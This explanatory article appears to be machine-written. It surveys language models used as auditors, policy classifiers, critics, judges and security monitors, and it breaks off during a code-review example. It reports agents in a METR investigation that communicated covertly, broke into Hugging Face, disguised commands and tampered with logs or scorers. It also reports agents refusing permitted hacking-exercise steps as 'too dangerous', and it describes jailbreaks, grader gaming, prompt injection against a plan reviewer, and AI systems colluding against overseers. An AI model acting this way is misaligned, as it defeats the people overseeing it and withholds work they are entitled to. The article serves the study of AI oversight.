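# Using language models to audit text, review code, design security and monitor systems

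## The proposal and the defences it is compared with

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to produce plausible text in reply to the text it is given. Most people know these models as chatbots, but they can also check work. Given an essay, a program's source code, a list of permissions or a log of commands, along with instructions on what counts as a problem, a language model returns a judgement and its reasons. The main uses of this checking in AI safety and computer security are auditing generated text, reviewing code for security flaws, helping to design permissions and other defences, and monitoring systems while they run. Before language models existed, people did all of this by reading and by using programs that apply fixed rules. The argument for using a language model is that it costs less than those methods and adapts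 to more kinds of problem.

A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else it needs tools, which are functions it can call, for example to read an email or make a bank transfer. A model with tools is an AI agent, and the program that runs it is its harness. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for such agents, describes how the model and harness work together. At each step the harness gives the model the user's task and the history of its tool calls with their results. The model replies with the next tool call or declares the task complete. Usage of the term "harness" varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves it for this loop and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. Anthropic's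 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, which is simplest.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent partly as a system that works with little to no human oversight. An auditing model would provide the missing oversight. It would usually read the agent's trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results on one task. A trajectory can mislead, as in Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked, when success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

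### How an audit runs

All four jobs have the same parts. A producer (a model, a program or a person) makes or does something. An LLM auditor is a language model set to judge another's output or actions. It receives the result and a written policy with plain-language instructions on what to look for and what counts as a violation. The auditor returns a verdict, and ordinary software acts on it by letting the item pass, flagging it for later reading, blocking it, or escalating it to a person at once.

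Suppose a bank runs a customer chatbot that must not promise investment returns. Before the customer sees a reply, the bank's software sends the draft and the conversation so far to a second model, the auditor, along with a policy, perhaps a page long, that explains what counts as a promise of returns and gives examples of replies that do and don't. The auditor answers in a fixed format, such as the label, rationale and confidence used in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), where a language model labels content against a platform's rules. The bank could block drafts that the auditor labels as violations with high confidence, and flag the doubtful ones.

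An auditor that reads code is a reviewer, and its verdict is a list of findings, which are the problems it reports, whether or not they are real. An auditor that watches a running system is a monitor. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests how reliably language models spot misbehaviour, gives its monitors the original task request and the resulting solution or trajectory. In design work, the auditor may check a draft list of permissions, and the usual action is to rewrite it.

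The wording of the policy matters a lot. Anthropic warns that vague criteria make a model's judgements inconsistent, and says a well-written test is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If a bank's compliance officers disagree about what counts as a promise, the bank should not expect a model to settle the question.

### Rules that people write in advance

A hand-built defence is a check whose rules people wrote beforehand. The simplest is the keyword filter. The bank could block every reply that contains "guaranteed return". That filter would let through "you cannot lose money on this" and block "no investment offers a guaranteed return", which is what the chatbot should tell customers.

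Static analysis uses fixed rules to search source code for known flaw patterns, without running the code. A typical rule reports every place where a program builds a database query by pasting in text that a user typed, since an attacker can type database commands there. The rule works because this flaw has a recognisable pattern. A web shop that lets one customer open another customer's invoice also has a serious flaw, but that flaw follows no general pattern. The code looks normal, and only somebody who knows what the shop is for can tell that a check is missing.

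Detection signatures apply the same idea to running systems. A signature might raise an alert whenever a machine on the company's network contacts an internet address that belongs to a known malware operator. If the operator moves to a new address, the alerts stop until somebody updates the signature.

An access policy, by contrast, fixes who may do what and does not depend on recognising an attack. For example, a policy might let accounts in the payroll group read the salary table and deny access to all others. That keeps out an intruder with a stolen marketing account, however clever the intruder is, but it does not prevent a payroll clerk from copying the table to sell it, because the clerk is allowed to read it.

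Anthropic's guide compares code-based checks, such as string matching and static analysis, with checks by a language model. Code-based checks are fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug, but brittle when an item varies from the expected pattern. Model-based checks are flexible and catch nuance, but they cost more, can give different answers on different runs, and need calibration against human judges. The comparison is about testing agents, not security, but the examples above suggest that much the same trade-off applies to security.

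### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of using AI systems to check each other has a history in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made it central to *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, his August 2022 plan for an imaginary AI company. He also explained it for general readers in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes. He calls the idea "AI checks and balances". Some systems would criticise other systems' plans, randomly audit their behaviour, and find and patch security holes before a badly behaved system could use them. In one version, the company re-examines AI-written code that its normal process has already approved, using a hundred times the usual effort.

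Karnofsky argues that a model trained to give answers people rate highly may learn to give answers that only look good, whereas an auditor would be rewarded for making a convincing case that a highly rated answer is misleading. He adds that an auditor may "think like" the system it audits, so it could notice a deception that people would miss, even if it is no more capable than they are in general. He also warns that the systems might cooperate against their overseers, a problem covered in a separate literature. A more relevant problem for everyday auditing is that it is hard to decide who is right when one model accuses another. Karnofsky compares the human referee to an eight-year-old who has asked one adult to watch another for lies and must now choose between their stories.

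Seth Herd's 2023 post *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* applies the idea to a single agent. After the agent drafts a plan, the harness calls a fresh instance of a language model that has seen none of the reasoning behind the plan, and asks it how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Further instances estimate how likely each bad outcome is. An ordinary program averages the estimates, and if the result passes a threshold, the agent revises the plan or asks a person. Herd expects developers to accept this because they want a review of whether the plan will work anyway, and a safety review can use the same machinery.

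Herd doesn't claim that the review is sufficient. The reviewer has the blind spots of the model it runs on, and developers will be tempted to weaken any review that uses too many resources or vetoes too many plans. A commenter beneath the post thought that simple prompts would produce bad lapses on complex subjects, and that a competent reviewer would need to be given whole textbooks, at considerable expense. Herd also noted that a plan could get past the reviewer if it contained text that the reviewer took as an instruction, a problem now known as prompt injection. For instance, the plan might contain the sentence "find ways this plan fulfills the given goals", and the reviewer might do that instead of looking for faults.

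The version closest to practical security work is Buck Shlegeris's June 2024 post for Redwood Research, *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. Shlegeris heads Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be untrustworthy. He starts from the worry that spies will steal a very capable model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and are all a thief needs to run it. He observes that any company in this position also has a very capable model that it can use for defence.

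He explicitly assumes that the models doing the checking are trusted, meaning only that they are not trying to subvert the security measures; they can still miss things or be tricked. He focuses on insider threats because, he argues, most outside attackers begin by gaining the ability to impersonate an insider. He expects models to make security policies practical that would otherwise take too much labour or only shift the need for trust to the people doing the checking. For example, a model could read every command employees type, carry out sensitive tasks in their place, write very detailed permissions, or investigate every suspicious event.

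These premises limit the argument's scope. Shlegeris sets aside the use of AI to harden software, which he considers useful but a separate matter, and he does not discuss auditing generated text. His post therefore supports using language models for permissions and monitoring, while the case for code review depends on Karnofsky's point about patching and on how well reviewers perform. Shlegeris is also "very unsure" whether his techniques would radically reduce security risk overall, though he thinks a model that understands a company's network well should make it much harder for insiders to steal large amounts of data. He left open whether the models of 2024 were good enough. Models have improved a great deal since, and researchers have measured how well they do several of these jobs.

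### The objection from human institutions

*Response to Holden’s alignment plan*, published in December 2022, objects to the basic idea, arguing that Karnofsky's tools are the ones people already use to govern one another. It likens reading a model's internal states to learning what motivates a colleague, limiting what a model can do to banning kinds of conduct that are hard to supervise, and AI checks and balances to review boards and separated departments. According to the post, people have used these methods for centuries, and their institutions have together produced a world in which the danger from powerful technologies keeps growing. It compares this to a sinking ship whose crew take on highly intelligent new passengers and organise them in the same way that has so far failed to stop the leaks. The post calls for a theory of trustworthiness first, because without one people can only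 use trial and error and copy past approaches.

A reply beneath the post argues that developers can combine these organisational methods with training, which shapes a model far more directly than any employer can shape an employee. It also argues that the comparison with all human institutions is unfair, since most of them never had human flourishing as their main aim and had to fit into the arrangements they inherited.

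Both points are reasonable, but a simpler problem with the objection is that it depends on judging review boards and audits by the state of the whole world. That can't show whether a particular check made things better or worse than they would have been without it. Audits in hospitals and banks can work even in a century that is going badly. For the ordinary jobs at issue here, such as finding flaws in code or spotting a strange command, a check is worthwhile if it catches enough problems to justify the money and effort spent on it, even if it doesn't make civilisation safe. The objection still applies where people would rely on mutual auditing among AI systems as the main protection against catastrophe, and Karnofsky and Herd hedge there too. The complaint about trial and error is also still valid, because without a theory, the only way to learn whether an LLM auditor works is to test it.

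### Two claims, and how to count errors

There are two claims to test. The first is that using a language model costs less than existing defences. Running a keyword filter over a message costs almost nothing, and running a language model over it costs more, so the claim makes sense only for the total cost, which includes the labour of writing rules, keeping them up to date, and reading whatever the rules flag or cannot judge. The second is that a language model is more versatile. One model, given a different written policy for each job, could do work that otherwise takes several separate tools, and could recognise a problem for which nobody has written a rule.

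Neither claim means much without error rates, since an auditor that flagged everything would be cheap and versatile too. Four quantities are needed:

- Recall is the share of real problems that the auditor reports.
- Precision is the share of the auditor's findings that are real problems.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the auditor flags.
- The base rate is the share of all audited items that are really problems.

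Sensitivity and detection rate are other names for recall, and positive predictive value is another name for precision. The miss rate in AutoMonitor-Bench is one minus recall.

For example, an auditor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate might check 1,000,000 items, of which 0.1% are bad.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless items | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
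| All items | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The auditor catches 950 of the 1,000 bad items. It also flags 9,990 harmless ones, because 1% of a very large number is still a large number. Precision is 950 out of 10,940, or about 8.7%. With $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $b$ for the base rate, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When problems are rare, the false positive rate affects precision far more than recall does. In the example, raising recall to 100% would lift precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to 49%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports the same effect, with about half of all detections false at those rates, so its prompts are tuned to produce few false positives while keeping recall above a minimum.

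*HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models on spotting invented references in academic papers. If 2% of references are invented, GPT-5.1's precision is 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 references it flags are genuine. This implies that the model was only about twice as likely to flag an invented reference as a genuine one. At a given base rate, precision depends only on this ratio of recall to false positive rate. The auditor with the higher ratio on a benchmark therefore has the higher precision at any base rate, though that precision can still be too low to be useful.

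Hand-built defences also raise many false alarms when bad cases are rare, sometimes more than language models do. *StepShield* (2026) compared a language model with a pattern-based guard at detecting AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions. The language model had a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, compared with 86% and 78% for the guard. In that test set, where 8.1% of runs were bad, precision was about 60% for the model and 9% for the guard. The language model did much better than this particular guard, but 8.1% is probably far above the rate in most workplaces. At a base rate of 0.1%, with the same recall and false positive rate, the model's precision would be under 2%.

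A detector can have a good headline score even when most of its alerts are false. A common score is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless item. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. Set to catch about 80% of attacks, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. When 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts were correct. Several detectors in the study also flagged harmless runs more often when those runs were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A false positive rate therefore depends partly on which harmless items the testers chose, and it may not be the same in another workplace.

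The precision an auditor needs depends on what happens to the items it flags. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors on incomplete trajectories, sets thresholds of at least 70% precision at a base rate of 8% and no more than a quarter of the bad cases missed. It calls these thresholds lenient, but no model it tested met both. They seem about right for an auditor that blocks things automatically, since at 8.7% precision more than nine in ten of the people it stopped would have done nothing wrong. If the auditor only sorts items for a human reader, 8.7% may be excellent, because the reader would go through about 12 items to find each bad one instead of 1,000.

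## Auditing generated text

Whoever sets up an auditor for generated text can ask it whether the text breaks a written policy, whether the available evidence supports the text's claims, or, more openly, what is wrong with the text. A text can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, a reply from a bank's chatbot might follow a policy against promising returns but quote an interest rate that the bank withdrew last year. Another reply might be compliant and accurate but leave out the fee that the customer asked about. A policy check needs only the policy and the text, while a check of claims also needs outside evidence, and an open-ended critique has no list of faults to work from.

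### Checking text against a policy

The older way to automate a policy check is to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. People label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under the policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce their labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the training data doesn't include the policy itself, so the classifier has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. It runs quickly and takes little compute, but collecting the examples takes a long time, and every policy change requires retraining.

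The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, take the policy as input each time they judge a text. Developers can download the models and run them on their own machines. Each model returns a label and the reasoning behind it. A video game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, test it on some posts, read the reasoning wherever the label looks wrong, and reword the policy the same afternoon. OpenAI first built the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding labels that matched human experts' judgements. OpenAI recommends the approach where a harm is new or changing, where the distinctions are too fine for a small classifier, where few labelled examples exist, or where a well-explained label matters more than a quick one.

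In OpenAI's internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels on all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. These scores probably make the models look worse than they are, because an error on any one policy makes the whole answer wrong. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies the test used, so accuracy on a single policy can't be calculated. On two public datasets, the larger model's F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision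 and recall) were 82.9% and 79.3%, and no other model in the test beat it by more than two points.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy. The reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some launches. To limit this, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the items they flag to Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that don't reflect the policy, so a person who reads it to find out why a post got its label may get a wrong explanation.

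Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also starts from a written policy but uses it to produce training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call the policy a constitution. It lists, in ordinary language, permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests that cover each category, along with harmless and harmful replies. The team produces more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known ways of disguising a request. It then trains two classifiers on the examples and on a large pool of ordinary harmless text. One classifier judges the user's request, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To change the policy, the team edits the constitution and runs the whole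 process again, which is more work than editing a page of instructions but much less than having people label thousands of new examples.

These classifiers defend against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get a model to ignore its safety training. The most worrying are universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for one that worked against a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for success. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of trying, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a chatbot close to useless.

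A retrained version was far more selective, mostly because the team expanded the list of harmless content and adjusted the thresholds. Jailbreaks worked 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers in place, but these tests used automated attacks rather than people who had studied this version. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later mentioned that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

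Sharma and colleagues also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the same job, with and without worked examples and written reasoning. The trained classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run than every prompted version. This is good evidence that training works better than prompting alone when the policy is stable and traffic is heavy. It is weaker evidence against gpt-oss-safeguard, because the prompted Claude was a general model from 2024, not specially trained to apply policies.

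### Making policy checks cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to these classifiers that reads the request and the reply together, because a reply that looks harmless by itself may be harmful as an answer to a particular request. That change alone increased the computation needed by half. A cascade then reduced the computation by using a simple check to screen everything and a more demanding one to look only at what the first flags. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a very simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

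| System | Added compute, relative to the earlier design | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

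The saving in computation is very large. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the computation used by one of its larger models. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, measured against the earlier design as Cunningham and colleagues built it for their comparison. Anthropic describes an 87% drop because it starts from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The final system refuses slightly more than the plainer cascade. The gain in security is also uncertain. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, where the earlier design's rate would predict about four, and a difference that small could be luck.

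Cascades suit this work because most text is harmless. If the first check costs $c_1$ per item, the second costs $c_2$, and the first sends on a share $e$ of the items, the average cost per item is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In the system with two classifiers, the small one used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The pair therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large one on everything. However, the second classifier can't catch anything the first one misses, so the recall of the whole cascade can't exceed the recall of the first classifier. Designers deal with this by making the first classifier flag generously, which does little harm when a flag only leads to a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces cascades to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, and cites recent work in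 which a probe backed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

### Checking whether claims are supported

Language models check facts poorly when they rely on memory. In an OpenAI test without internet access, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model answered 14% of about four thousand short factual questions correctly and 82% wrongly. The model is fairly small and OpenAI never meant it for this purpose, but even a model trained on far more facts couldn't supply a particular bank's current fees from memory. Checking factual claims therefore requires documents to compare the text with. The usual method is to split the text into claims, retrieve evidence for each, and give each a verdict.

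Suppose the bank's chatbot drafts this reply:

> The Harbour account pays 3% interest. You can withdraw money at any time without a fee, and the rate is fixed for two years. It is our most popular account.

A model first rewrites the reply as separate claims that each make sense alone. The second sentence contains two claims, and the model has to replace "the rate" and "it" with what they refer to, or the search would return nothing useful. Software then searches the bank's documents for passages related to each claim, and a model compares the claim with the passages found.

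| Claim | Passage found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Harbour account pays 3% interest. | "3% a year on balances up to $50,000" | Partly supported |
| Customers can withdraw money from the Harbour account at any time without a fee. | "One free withdrawal a month, then $5 each" | Contradicted |
| The Harbour account's interest rate is fixed for two years. | "Rate fixed for 24 months from opening" | Supported |
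| The Harbour account is the bank's most popular account. | None | No evidence found |

This is more useful than a single verdict on the whole reply because the bank can see which sentence to correct and why. The last claim may well be true, but the auditor has only established that the documents don't confirm it. The bank has to decide whether its chatbot may make such claims.

Any of the steps can go wrong. The split can drop a qualification such as "up to" or "usually" and turn a true statement into a false one. The search can return last year's terms, so the model compares the claim with the wrong text. The model can also fill gaps from memory. One precaution is to make it quote the passage it relied on, since ordinary software can confirm that the quotation appears in the document. Errors also accumulate over a long text. If 95% of verdicts are right, a report with 40 claims will have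 two wrong verdicts on average. The method also checks only what a text contains, so a reply that leaves out an important fee can still pass.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically solve these problems. In one part of *Confirmation bias* (2025), people used online research to check long answers written by GPT-4, and some also received research guidance from GPT-4. The study concluded that it is hard to give meaningful help to people judging a system they know is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". People have reason to believe a mostly reliable system, so they may look for evidence that agrees with its answers, a tendency called confirmation bias.

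### Finding out what is wrong

An open-ended critique can catch faults that no policy mentions, but it also lets the auditor complain about anything. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to find faults in ChatGPT's answers. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) is still useful because it describes in detail how the team made the critic and what went wrong with it.

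CriticGPT receives a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted part of the answer. Training it required answers with known faults. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. To exclude easy cases, the team also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a second model to predict these ratings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model would rate highly. The inserted bugs made the ratings more trustworthy because raters could check whether a critique had found the bug instead of relying on how convincing it sounded.

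Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues point out that better human reviewers surely exist. The code samples were also short, and the inserted bugs differed from those that models make on their own.

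CriticGPT's main problem was that it invented bugs much more often than the human reviewers did. It also made trivial complaints much more often. The team found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include a false one. They could adjust this trade-off between recall and precision by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing among them with a score that gave more or less credit for each extra comment. They did not know which balance would be best in practice.

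Contractors who started from a CriticGPT draft often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented problems. No setting of CriticGPT alone gave as good a combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy. This suggests having the model search for possible faults and a person reject the false ones, which is easier than finding faults from scratch.

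The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a human had already rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second reviewers worked without critiques, they gave only 6% of "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out, so the comparison doesn't show a fourfold improvement in human judgement. Picking out bad answers is useful in itself, but reviewers who have just read a critique may also be too ready to accept it.

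In a very small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. This suggests that sharing a critique may make reviewers' ratings more alike, though four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement. Even so, reviewers who have all read the same critique shouldn't count as independent opinions.

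Later work on critics has had mixed results. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) called a model's critiques of academic articles "hardly insightful", and human experts rated them below the abstracts that the model wrote. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to criticise each step of its own mathematical reasoning, which raised the share of wrong steps it detected from 31.6% to 57.3%. The model still missed more than four in ten, and another language model had labelled which steps were wrong.

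*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that critiques from a weaker model helped a stronger model improve its answers, even on competition mathematics, where the weaker model solved 40% of problems on its first try and the stronger one 72%. But the study also found signs that a good critique could help with answers other than the one it was written for, perhaps by listing common mistakes or overlooked conditions. An improved answer therefore doesn't prove that the critic found the actual fault. An auditor whose findings go to a person or are used to block a text has to be right about that particular text.

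### Scoring the auditors

All of these tests need something to compare the auditor's verdicts with, and it is usually a set of human labels. Simple agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If 5% of replies break the bank's policy, an auditor that passes everything agrees with the human labels 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

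Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the auditor that passes everything, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 95%, so kappa is 0.

People disagree with each other too, so a sensible test first measures the kappa between two humans on the same items. If two compliance officers reach only 0.6, a model that scores 0.6 against either of them agrees with that officer about as much as a colleague would. Better materials can raise human agreement. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more about critiques when they had a description of the known bug.

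Current models differ a lot as judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested them on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. Three Claude models averaged a kappa of 0.770, ranging from 0.653 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.875 for Opus 4.6. Three OpenAI models averaged 0.467, but that average mixes GPT-4o, from 2024, with the much newer GPT-5.4, so it is a poor guide to the company's latest models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 reached 0.720 at a fraction of the price of the leading models. Buyers would do better to test several judges on their own material than to choose by price or brand.

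Agreement scores don't show what a judge is responding to, so researchers change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the verdict changes. When a judge compares two answers, the simplest test is to swap their order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, puts position bias, the preference for an answer in a particular position, at up to 10 to 15 percentage points. It recommends judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdict flips, which doubles the number of judgments. It also suggests using several judges, asking for reasons before the verdict, and telling the judge to ignore the order. Some recent judges seem to need these measures less. *Reliability without Validity* measured an average position bias of 0.020 for the Claude models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5, where zero means no bias.

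Judges have also tended to prefer longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. *Reliability without Validity* measured this effect at about a tenth of what studies of 2023-era models had reported, but it used only one set of criteria and one way of varying the length, and it does not claim that the bias has disappeared in general. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned for one company's model may not work for another's. In the same paper, style bias scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, with judges favouring heavily formatted text. The studies use different measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but formatting now looks like a bigger concern than order or length, at least for the better judges. Some judges also favour text from their own model family.

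A bias that is small on ordinary text can become large when someone tries to exploit it. The people attacking Anthropic's 2025 prototype were paid according to scores from a grading model, and some raised their scores by producing very long replies that were bound to mention some items on the grader's list. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful attackers had mainly exploited the grading rather than getting around the classifiers.

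Most audits judge one text at a time, so swapping the order of two answers doesn't apply to them. The bank can run a similar test by adding irrelevant sentences to a reply, or removing its formatting, and checking that the verdict stays the same. Another remedy in the handbook is to cut texts to a fixed length before judging them. This is reasonable for comparing the quality of two answers, but a policy check could miss a violation in the part that was cut.

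### Searching large sets of transcripts

An auditor may also have to go through thousands of texts when nobody knows exactly what they contain. This is common with AI agent transcripts, which can be extremely long. Auditors usually combine random sampling, automatic searches, summaries and human reading.

Random sampling is good for estimating how common something is. If a behaviour occurred in 1% of transcripts, a random sample of 300 would miss it only about 5% of the time, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. So if a person reads 300 transcripts and finds nothing, the true rate is probably below 1%. But a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts has only a 3% chance of appearing in such a sample, so finding events that rare requires searching the whole set.

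Some searches don't need a language model. *Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing agent transcripts, has "structural" scanners that extract information with ordinary code and "judged" scanners that put questions to a model. The built-in judged scanners are off unless the user turns them on, a sensible default given what they cost. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives an example where simple searches fall short. Agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises, and some of the low-scoring transcripts showed that they had refused to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". Some of the refusals were clear to a reader but contained no obvious keywords. The guide suggests first questioning a model about a few transcripts, then turning the useful questions into scanners that run over the whole set.

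When auditors don't know what to look for, a model can write a short summary of every transcript, and software can group similar summaries. A person then reads some transcripts from each large group and every transcript in the small, odd ones. A summary may omit a single strange command among a thousand ordinary ones, or repeat an agent's false claim that it finished the job. The summaries are therefore best used to choose which transcripts to read, with the transcripts themselves as the evidence.

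In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used language models to investigate the behaviour of OpenAI agents, with help from Redwood Research. The month before, while taking a cybersecurity test, the agents had found a way to communicate with each other and had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to analyse. They had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", using about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free.

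METR adjusted its conclusions to what the models could do. Its message classifier was especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's automatic scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR merged the two categories. To estimate how far one coordinating agent's influence had spread, METR took a random sample of 30 agent runs and found that 9 had received assignments that originated with that agent. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even a perfect reader would have been misled by the transcripts in places, because agents had disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7% of those METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

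Investigators who use a model to search text should also read a sample of the text it did not flag. Suppose the model flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and a person confirms all 100 by reading them. The person then reads 300 of the 9,900 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing. As many as 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still be real cases, which would mean 99 missed cases. After reading 400 transcripts, the investigators could be confident only that the model had found at least about half of the real cases.

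## Reviewing code for security flaws

A claim about code is often easier to check than a claim in an essay, because someone can run the program. The reviewer is usually an agent whose harness lets it open and search files and sometimes run the program. A large program has far too many files to fit in one prompt, so the reviewer has to choose which to read, and if it chooses poorly it can miss a flaw it would have recognised at once.

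### The steps of a review

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), who both work at Airbnb, describe in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* the instructions the company gives a model that audits existing code. The model starts by mapping the entry points, where requests or data arrive from outside, such as web addresses and upload forms. It also lists dangerous operations, such as running a database query. Next it traces data that an outsider controls to see whether any of it reaches a dangerous operation unchecked, which security engineers call taint analysis. It then confirms that every entry point has a working access check, the code that decides whether a particular user may do a particular thing.

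This work produces suspicions. The reviewer turns each one into a hypothesis, meaning a specific statement of who could do what, and then tests it and reports the result. Suppose the web shop that lets one customer open another's invoice has three endpoints, which are web addresses that accept requests:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/{id}")
def show_invoice(id, user):
    invoice = load_invoice(id)
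    require_owner(invoice, user)
    return invoice

@app.get("/invoices/{id}/history")
def show_history(id, user):
    invoice = load_invoice(id)
    require_owner(invoice, user)
    return invoice.history

@app.get("/invoices/{id}/pdf")
def download_pdf(id, user):
    invoice = load_invoice(id)
    return make_pdf(invoice)
```

The function `require_owner` stops the request unless the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer. The first two endpoints call it and the third doesn't. If `load_invoice` passes the invoice number to the database safely, taint analysis finds nothing wrong. The access audit flags the third endpoint because that endpoint returns the same data as the other two without checking ownership.

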